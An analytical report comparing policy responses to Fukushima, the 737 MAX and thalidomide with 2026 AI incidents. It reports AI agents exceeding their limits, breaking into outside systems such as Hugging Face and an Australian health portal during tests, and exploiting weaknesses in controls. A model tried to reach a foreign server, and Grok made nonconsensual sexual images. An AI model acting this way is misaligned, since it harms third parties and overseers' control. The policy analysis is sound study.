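In the EU's stress tests after Fukushima, operators assessed how each plant would cope with extreme natural events, a long loss of power and cooling, and a severe accident. National regulators checked these assessments, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. Switzerland and Ukraine, which are outside the EU, also took part.

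The tests had no pass mark, and each government still decided whether to keep its reactors. Germany and France could therefore use the same tests while making opposite plans for nuclear power.

By February 2015, nearly all the convention's parties with nuclear plants had completed or promised a similar review, according to a speech by the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). The EU went further in July 2014 with a directive that, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, required regulators to show how old reactors could be upgraded to limit the effects of an accident.

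Switzerland tried to make a similar aim binding worldwide. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety under which countries would have to design and build plants to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Few countries objected in principle to this requirement for new reactors, but countries disagreed over a second sentence in the amendment, which applied the same objectives to existing reactors.

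The United States had many old reactors, and American experts conceded that requiring major changes might force many of them to close. Reactor manufacturers also worried that detailed requirements might favour their competitors' designs. For example, some designs keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while others catch it underneath.

Russia changed sides during the debate. In May 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev was calling for compulsory international rules, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin to Push Nuke Rules at G8* (2011). Swissinfo reported that by early 2015 Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, was resisting the amendment together with the United States, even though relations between the two were at a low point because of the war in Ukraine.

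Opponents argued that ratifying the amendment would take years and delay the improvements that everyone wanted, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). The argument may have been convenient, but it had some basis, because countries had agreed in 2005 to amend another treaty, on protecting nuclear material, and that change had still not taken effect ten years later.

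Switzerland's proposed amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety needed a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three-quarters of the 77 parties, so any 20 could have blocked it by not ratifying. Even if it had passed, countries that did not ratify it could have ignored it. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, thought forcing a vote would have been counterproductive because the United States, China and India would have stayed out, according to ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*.

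The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration unanimously on 9 February 2015. It contains much the same objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Wanner considered the declaration more specific than the amendment on some points, such as large and early releases of radioactive material. But it is not legally binding, so France's regulator called it a setback.

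| Agreement | Time after the accident | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and assistance conventions | 5 months after Chernobyl | Binding duties to report accidents and cooperate on emergency help |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years after Chernobyl | Binding but general safety principles, with reviews by other countries |
| Swiss amendment | Abandoned almost 4 years after Fukushima | Nothing; it would have set binding design objectives for new and existing reactors |
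| Vienna Declaration | Almost 4 years after Fukushima | Similar objectives, without legal force and with more freedom for existing reactors |

Governments agreed sooner when they did not have to change their reactors. The comparison is imperfect because the notification convention followed Chernobyl, which contaminated much of Europe, and the amendment followed an accident that did not. But Chernobyl did not lead to binding design standards either.

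### The Boeing 737 MAX

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier. In both crashes, false data from a sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators had let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, but after the second they grounded it almost everywhere within days. It was only the eighth aircraft type to face such a ban, according to the South China Morning Post's *How every Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in five days*.

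| Date in March 2019 | Who suspended flights |
|---|---|
| 11 | China and Indonesia, along with several airlines |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, and several European countries, followed by the EU's aviation agency |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States |

China had 97 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of the world's fleet. FlightGlobal noted that people could at first dismiss China's decision to ground them as politics. Fortune (2019) reported that on the same day, a Singaporean airline was still flying the MAX, Thailand had no plans to ground it, and Southwest Airlines in the United States said it was confident in its 34 aircraft.

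Regulators normally make similar decisions about an aircraft because they rely heavily on the authority in the country where it was designed, in this case the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA kept saying that the MAX was airworthy, so the other regulators had to break with it, and national policies diverged for two days before converging. The Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* interpreted China's decision as a sign that the FAA was no longer the only authority that mattered.

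The European agency gave the similarity between the crashes as one reason for its decision. It also said it had no direct access to the investigation, and it treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution. Canada's transport minister initially called a grounding premature and said he would fly on the aircraft himself. He changed his mind after seeing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA also cited new evidence when it acted later that day. Shared information may explain the Canadian and US decisions, but China and Europe had acted without it.

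Regulators could ground the MAX quickly because they already had the power to do so without a new law or treaty, and they could reverse the decision later. After Fukushima, governments had claimed that their own reactors were safer, but they could not plausibly say the same of their MAX aircraft, which all had essentially the same software. Grounding the MAX also caused little disruption for some countries. Flightradar24 reported that Australia banned the plane although none of its airlines flew it.

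Each ban also made it harder for the remaining countries to hold out. Airlines could not fly the aircraft through closed airspace, and a regulator that waited would be blamed more if a third one crashed. The United States may have held out longest partly because its airlines could keep flying the aircraft in a large domestic market, and because grounding it would cast doubt on the FAA's decision to certify it. The order of events can't show how much regulators copied one another rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

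Regulators agreed much less closely on when to let the aircraft return.

| Authority | Approved the return | Days after the United States | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | 0 | New software, wiring changes and simulator training |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 | 63 | Similar changes, plus a way to silence a false stall warning |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | 70 | Similar to Canada's, plus temporary limits on using the autopilot for some precision landings |
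| China | 2 December 2021 | 379 | Boeing's changes, after a separate Chinese review |

These four authorities had suspended flights within two days of each other, but their approvals to resume them were spread over more than a year. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The trade dispute between China and the United States may have contributed to that delay, so its length does not show only how dangerous Chinese officials thought the aircraft was.

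A temporary grounding does little harm compared with another crash, so even a small probability of danger can justify it. If regulators ground an aircraft whenever they see at least a 5% chance of a serious fault, one that estimates 10% and another that estimates 60% will both ground it. Each will lift the ban only when it is confident enough that the repair works, and that may happen at very different times. Regulators had also become less willing to trust the FAA's judgement.

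Regulators allowed the MAX to return on different dates but under much the same technical conditions. Boeing wanted to sell one version of the aircraft worldwide, so regulators assessed the same set of changes and added only a few requirements of their own.

### Thalidomide and drug law

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill. It turned out to cause severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1961. More than 10,000 children worldwide had such defects, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. *History*, by the German drug regulator BfArM, explains that German manufacturers only had to register a new medicine at the time.

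The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence of the drug's safety and never approved it. But the company that wanted to sell it had distributed 2.5 million pills to doctors for trials. About 20,000 patients took them, and the FDA linked birth defects in 17 babies to the drug, according to Medical News Today.

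The United States still changed its law long before West Germany. In October 1962, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe and tightened the rules for clinical trials. West Germany adopted its main reform in 1976, and its licensing system took effect in 1978.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices. His bill was stuck in congressional committees before the thalidomide disaster, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide and birth defects*. The disaster gave the bill's supporters a reason to demand a vote, although they had to drop most of its price measures.

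The law was only partly a response to what had gone wrong. American companies had been required to show evidence of safety since 1938, which is why Kelsey could hold up the drug. The law's requirement to prove effectiveness would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. The new rules on trials were more relevant, because most American patients had received the drug in trials that few doctors monitored properly. As with the Patriot Act, Congress passed some measures that had been available before the event and others that addressed it more directly.

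West Germany had adopted its first comprehensive drug law in 1961, only months before thalidomide was withdrawn. Its politicians had just settled the issue and had no stricter bill waiting, which may help explain why the main reform took so long. In 1964 they did require more information about testing. In 1965, largely because of thalidomide, the European Economic Community adopted a directive requiring member countries to authorise medicines before sale. The disaster therefore changed German law partly through European legal harmonisation.

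On a rough scale of drug regulation, 0 means that a manufacturer only has to register a drug, 1 that it must provide evidence of safety, and 2 that it must also prove effectiveness. Before the thalidomide disaster, the United States scored 1 and West Germany 0. By the end of 1962, the gap had doubled because the United States had moved to 2 while West Germany remained at 0. By 1978, both countries scored 2. A researcher who looked only at the first two years would have concluded that thalidomide drove the countries apart.

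The thalidomide case is strong evidence against the idea that the country with the most victims will reform first. The American public also treated its narrow escape as a warning. Near misses often reassure people, and defenders of the existing law could have pointed out that the FDA had kept the drug off the market. But newspapers made Kelsey a heroine, and people could easily imagine what would have happened if a less stubborn official had reviewed the application. Senators who wanted stricter rules had a bill and could use her story to argue for it.

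The later convergence is harder to attribute to the disaster because, between 1962 and 1978, medicine also became more complex, European law developed, and German officials could observe how the American system worked. Even under similar laws, the two regulators could make different decisions about the same drug.

### Why the nuclear amendment failed

The quick responses in these cases all relied on texts or powers that existed before the disaster. Negotiators had guidelines for the notification convention, aviation regulators had emergency powers, and Congress had Kefauver's bill. But a prepared text was not enough in Switzerland in 2013, even though other European countries were already adopting similar requirements.

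Cost better explains why the amendment failed. Notification cost almost nothing in normal times, and a grounding was temporary, but the amendment could have required permanent and expensive changes to old reactors. Most EU countries found it easy to support because their own rules already required something similar, while the United States would have had to change its approach.

Supporters of the amendment also had no effective way to put pressure on countries that refused it. Switzerland could not stop a reactor in the United States from operating, whereas a country can ban a foreign aircraft from its airspace or a medicine from its pharmacies. The EU could bind its own members because they had already accepted its authority.

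The amendment was expensive and its supporters had little leverage, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The Vienna Declaration provides a little more evidence, because the same governments accepted similar objectives on the day they abandoned the amendment. Removing the legal obligation made agreement possible, but the declaration's wording also gave them more freedom over existing plants, which may have mattered too.

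Nuclear standards could converge over time without another treaty, because most governments accepted the objectives for new reactors. As old plants close, a larger share of the world's reactors should meet those objectives. But many governments are now extending the lives of old reactors, which will postpone this convergence.

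## How governments have responded to AI incidents

People who want international rules for AI often point to Chernobyl, which led to two treaties within five months, and hope that an AI accident would lead to treaties too. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to show a larger danger but not itself catastrophic.

In 2026 governments responded to two kinds of AI incident. In January, people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. From July, AI companies disclosed that AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

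### Who expected a warning shot to work

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the head of an AI company had described a Chernobyl-scale disaster to him as the best case because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell explained that a company that stopped on its own would lose its investors, so someone has to make all the companies stop together, and that the executive did not expect governments to do that until after a disaster. The remark is second-hand, and Russell does not name the executive.

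*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on the global governance of AI, likewise argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations the Second. These examples suggest that a crisis may be necessary, but not that it is enough, and both wars killed far more people than any warning shot would. The review gives climate change as a caution, because governments still find it hard to act even though scientists largely agree about the problem.

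Governments might also cooperate without a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states have more room to cooperate as they come to believe that uncontrolled AI would harm them more. In 2023, after a series of expert warnings, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and several governments later set up institutes to study AI safety. But the declaration was not binding, so it is weak evidence that countries would accept limits on their own companies.

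The essay *Warning shots* makes the most hopeful argument, which is that leaders who understood that an AI incident could kill everyone, including them, would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. It rejects the comparison to oil spills and reactor accidents because politicians could wait for those disasters to happen before acting. But leaders would need to believe already that AI is this dangerous, and a warning shot is supposed to be what convinces them.

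### Who expected dispute or a faster race

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. A reader commented on the essay that nothing very bad happens in a warning shot, by definition, so sceptics can dismiss it as a minor bug that engineers will soon fix. Supporters of nuclear power reacted similarly in Plous's experiment. More incidents of this kind could drive sceptics and people worried about AI further apart.

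*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions an incident would have to meet to produce an effective response. Among other things, the incident has to be sudden, surprising and vivid, and people have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. Someone also needs to have a policy ready. The essay applies most of these conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks, and concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will meet them all.

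Cyberattacks that did not involve AI show how much the public response depends on what people notice. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did no physical damage, but the company shut its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. The essay predicts that after a serious AI-assisted attack, people would mostly call for more AI to defend against the next one. It also predicts that if a foreign enemy was responsible, people would blame the enemy and pay little attention to the technology.

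A mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a warning shot alone would not slow a race between AI developers. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that winning the race is worth W to a company and that a disaster would cost every company D, whoever caused it. Let s be the chance of a disaster if the company itself leads the race, and r the chance if its rival leads. Then

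advantage of leading = W + (r − s) × D

If a company thinks it and its rival are equally dangerous (r = s), the cost of a disaster doesn't affect the advantage of leading, so a warning shot that made everyone expect a worse disaster would not change what the company does. If each company thinks its rival is more reckless, the warning shot makes the race faster. For example, suppose winning is worth 10 (W) and the company sees a 20% chance of disaster if its rival leads (r) and a 10% chance if it leads itself (s). Raising the cost of a disaster (D) from 50 to 200 then doubles the advantage of leading from 15 to 30.

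In this model, a warning shot can work only by changing what companies have to pay. If a company owed a penalty of 150 whenever its own system caused a disaster, its expected penalty would be 10% of 150, or 15, which would cancel the original advantage of 15. The model is severe because it assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that nobody can enforce an agreement to slow down. But it explains how everyone could become more frightened of AI without anyone slowing down.

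The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a warning shot that started a race. In 1957 it alarmed Americans, who saw it as evidence that a rival was ahead of them and tried to catch up. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put billions of dollars into education. The budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959, according to the essay *Warning shots*. An incident that shows how powerful AI has become could have the same effect, even if it also shows that AI is dangerous.

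### The Grok images

Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot built into it, would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The victims lived in many countries and could often recognise themselves. It was clear without an investigation which company's product had made the images.

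Governments responded within weeks, mostly with powers or proposals they already had.

| Jurisdiction | Main response in January 2026 | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| India | Ordered X on 2 January to deal with the images and report back within 72 hours | Rules on the duties of online platforms |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Powers to block obscene material |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Powers over online content |
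| United Kingdom | Regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January; ministers promised to bring a new offence into force | Online Safety Act of 2023; Parliament had passed the offence in 2025 |
| United States | Senate passed a bill on 13 January to let victims sue; California opened an investigation the next day | Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024 |
| European Union | Opened a formal investigation on 26 January | Digital Services Act of 2022 |

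All six governments responded, but they chose different instruments, as Holzinger and Knill would expect of governments that face the same problem independently. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access, which was the strictest measure and also the easiest to reverse, much like the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards.

X helped make the outcome more similar across countries. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Like Boeing, X had a reason to prefer one version of its product for every country. But it limited some features only where they were illegal, so the product still differed between countries.

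The dates suggest that the scandal made governments use existing laws sooner or more forcefully, which is a narrower effect than the worldwide wave of regulation some press reports described. British ministers had not yet brought their offence into force when the scandal began, and it gave them a reason to hurry. These six governments drew attention because they responded, so their cases can't show how often governments ignored the images.

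The clearest new legal rule came later, in the European Union, which banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It was added to a bill that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone some duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Supporters of a ban could therefore use a bill that was already moving through the EU's institutions, although campaigners had wanted action against such tools before January.

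The scandal gives only limited reason to hope that a warning shot would prompt governments to act. Nonconsensual sexual images were already widely recognized as wrong, and many countries had laws against them. Governments could respond without deciding whether AI in general was too dangerous, and most defenders of AI development had no reason to defend the images.

### The breaches by AI agents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during an internal test of the models' ability to attack computer systems. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About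 half affected outside parties, including an Australian government health portal.

An executive at a security company wrote the article, and his company may profit from concern about such incidents. He thinks the true number is over 80, but that figure is his own count. The cases also vary widely in seriousness, so neither number measures how much harm the agents did.

Because the companies were American, the United States had the most direct power to respond. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Companies that defied an emergency order would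 face fines of up to $20 million a day.

Two days is very little time to write a bill, so its sponsors may well have had the idea ready, as we would expect from Kingdon's theory. As introduced, the bill might not apply to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress met in January.

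The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the oversight of advanced AI, grew out of a June draft, so its sponsors had begun work before the breach became public. It would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reporting. By November, one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The breaches may have encouraged the change, but Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress.

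Other members of Congress proposed security standards for agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) links one such bill to the Hugging Face breach in its opening headline. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making companies criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). In the race model, liability is one of the few things that could slow developers. But Hawley's support for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

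Several later bills focused on defence. In November, House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cyber threats (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). One would create a board to investigate major incidents, but the board could not make or enforce rules, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. In the same month, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House for stronger standards for agents and faster use of AI in cyber defence, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). *Warning shots for AI existential risk* had predicted roughly this reaction to cyberattacks.

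### The White House accord

In June, before the breaches, President Donald Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before their release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the results. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the administration had apparently moved towards lighter regulation while concern about AI was still rising.

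The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". By that reading, the administration saw the incidents as a reason for companies to be more careful, but not to slow down.

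Trump also ordered officials to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027. Its jobs include considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

The accord has had some practical consequences. On 3 December officials met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies promised to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These are still only promises, though the public can check whether the companies hire the auditors.

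The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts connects this to the wave of breaches, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach can't have been the original reason for the investigation, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

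### The October guidance

On 16 October three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The others were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies advise companies to give agents as little access as possible, watch for unexpected activity, and prepare ways to shut agents down. They also advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls.

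The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyberattack. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies that follow the practices would therefore keep records of near misses as well as incidents.

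The guidance is more relevant to the breaches than the Kill Switch bill because it deals with testing. But NIST presented it as a step towards carrying out a recommendation in the White House's AI plan of July 2025, and it builds on a workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Officials were already working on the subject, though the breaches may have influenced what they wrote or how quickly they finished.

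NIST, NSA and CISA have issued voluntary incident practices. Companies must still follow existing laws on reporting cyberattacks, but they can choose whether to share details of control incidents and near misses with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A TechRadar contributor objects that the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents and offers little to the organisations that agents break into.

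### Which measures were already under way

The table compares the dates of the main measures with 21 July, when OpenAI made its disclosure. It includes laws that American states had already passed, because news reports about AI regulation can easily present them as part of the reaction.

| Measure | Date | Already under way? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's laws on advanced AI | 2025 and early 2026 | Yes | Yes |
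| Illinois's law on audits of AI developers | Signed before the disclosures | Yes | Yes |
| Government examination of models before release | June 2026 | Yes | No |
| EU delay of duties for high-risk systems | In force 27 July | Yes, proposed in November 2025 | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Unclear | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, later introduced | Yes | Not passed |
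| White House accord | 29 September | Apparently not | No |
| Guidance on control incidents | 16 October | Partly | No |

The binding laws in the table were all under way before the breaches became public. The measures that more clearly followed the breaches are either voluntary or bills that Congress has not passed. Among the American responses, the Super Intelligence Force has the strongest claim to being a policy change, and its task is to coordinate and report.

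Birkland looks for effects over two years, so it is still early to judge the effect of the breaches. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some have promised hearings on how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to assess AI incidents as they happen. If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of the breaches from that of the election.

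Attention rose in Congress, where members linked several bills to the breaches and the Senate held a hearing. Changes in public beliefs are harder to judge. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That figure combines concern about AI with local disputes over data centres, and there is no equivalent figure from before July. In an older Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the breaches or the Grok scandal changed anyone's mind.

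### Responses outside the United States

The European Union relaxed part of its timetable for AI regulation in the same month that the breaches became public. It postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission had proposed this delay eight months earlier, so the breaches did not cause it, and they came too late to stop it. The dates alone could wrongly suggest that Europe weakened its rules in response to an AI incident.

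Britain and Australia had helped to write guidance on AI agents before July. On 1 May their cyber security agencies and those of the United States, Canada and New Zealand published more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The guidance advised organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and keep people in charge. The five countries had not agreed to restrict anything, but they had moved closer together on advice without waiting for a public shock, probably because their agencies already worked together.

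In September the British government's update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced systems, while Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The committee's main concern was human rights, so its call is not good evidence that it was reacting to the breaches. Australia had a more direct interest, because an agent had reached one of its government's systems. An AI test can therefore affect a country on another continent, which a reactor test would be very unlikely to do.

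Two sets of AI rules took effect close to incidents that cannot have prompted them. South Korea's main AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, during the Grok scandal and six months before the breaches became public, but parliament had passed it in December 2024. China's rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure.

In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Like the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, such a channel doesn't require governments to change the technology itself.

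### Harm that is hard to see

A reactor accident leaves evidence that outsiders can measure. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet government admitted that anything was wrong. An AI agent that enters a computer system may leave only records in a log, and the system's owner may not recognise them. People may also suspect AI when it had no part. In November 2026, after problems that included a halt to US air travel, the top US homeland security official had to explain that ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks, were the cause.

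Researchers can't easily count AI incidents either. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a rise in reports may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that more incidents come to light. As a rough formula,

reports = amount of use × rate of harm × share of cases reported

Reports of AI incidents can increase without any change in the danger. If companies run agents a million times and one run in 100,000 goes wrong, there are ten incidents. If the share that companies report rises from 20% to 80%, the public hears of eight incidents instead of two. Something like this may have happened after July, when companies had a new reason to search their records.

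Unlike for most other AI systems, researchers can calculate accidents per mile for self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and publishes how far their cars have driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with a public database that relies on news reports, and concluded that the database alone could not establish the level of risk. Reports also reached the database an average of about 170 days after the incident. Abraham and colleagues suggest that panels of experts should judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control, much as health agencies do when figures on an epidemic are incomplete.

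### Evidence that companies hold

The company that runs an AI agent holds most of the evidence about the agent's behaviour. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulations and standards typically leave monitoring to the organisations that develop or use AI systems. Other dangerous industries systematically collect near-miss reports, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A foreign government that wants to know whether an incident could happen at its own agencies may have to rely on the company's account.

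Companies can take a long time to disclose AI incidents. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of its health portal, according to TechRadar. The Soviet government disclosed the Chernobyl accident within three days. Companies may need time to discover what their agents did, so a long delay does not prove that anyone hid it. But people in the affected country lose the chance to react while the event is news.

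The law often does not require anyone to report an AI incident. Governments define reportable incidents so differently that a breach that injured nobody during a test could count under one definition but not another.

| Text | Would it cover such a breach? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, unless it seriously harmed property, infrastructure or people's rights |
| California and New York laws | Only in special cases, such as an agent deceiving its developer to escape controls and so raising the risk of catastrophe |
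| AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | No, because it leaves out structured testing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Yes, if the agent's uninstructed actions were significant, but reporting is voluntary |

The binding texts mostly cover harm that has already happened, and the text that covers the breaches best is not binding. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that even rival countries could agree on a common definition of an AI incident. They would also have to decide what information to share and with whom, because a detailed report might reveal a weakness that a rival could exploit. The paper therefore argues that cooperation is likely to be safer on general standards than on particular systems.

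### Rivalry and repetition

Military rivalry gives governments a reason to keep developing AI after an incident. Countries also competed to sell nuclear reactors, but no government thought that closing a power station would leave it defenceless. In October 2026 two members of Congress proposed voluntary standards to protect American AI models from foreign copying and to use AI in defending infrastructure. One of them, George Whitesides, gave safety as a reason to stay ahead of China, saying that each month of keeping it from "stealing our progress" gained time to build safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

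Rivalry also affects how people interpret an incident. In a letter to the White House, Cantwell and Rounds mentioned a Chinese-developed model that had tried to connect to a server in China during a Canadian company's test. The attempt could be a fault, like some of the American cases, or a deliberate feature. American officials may be quicker to suspect a deliberate feature in a Chinese model than in an American one, and the reverse may be true of Chinese officials. Suspicion can therefore make a rival's accident seem like an attack, which differs from the effect of symbolic distance, which made Fukushima seem irrelevant in some countries.

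AI incidents have also come much closer together than nuclear accidents. Thirty-two years separated Three Mile Island from Fukushima, with Chernobyl in between. The AI companies made an average of nearly two disclosures a week from July to October. Frequent incidents could keep a policy window open, or give officials a second chance to act after a first bill failed. But people could also get used to such news, as Birkland's work on frequent disasters suggests.

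The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how much to learn from them. Anthropic mainly blamed its cases on faults in how it had set up and run its tests, including a misunderstanding that left test machines connected to the live internet. If one such mistake caused several breaches, together they are little more than one piece of evidence. If agents from four companies broke out of differently designed tests for similar reasons, the evidence of a general danger is much stronger. Outsiders need the companies' records to tell which of these happened.
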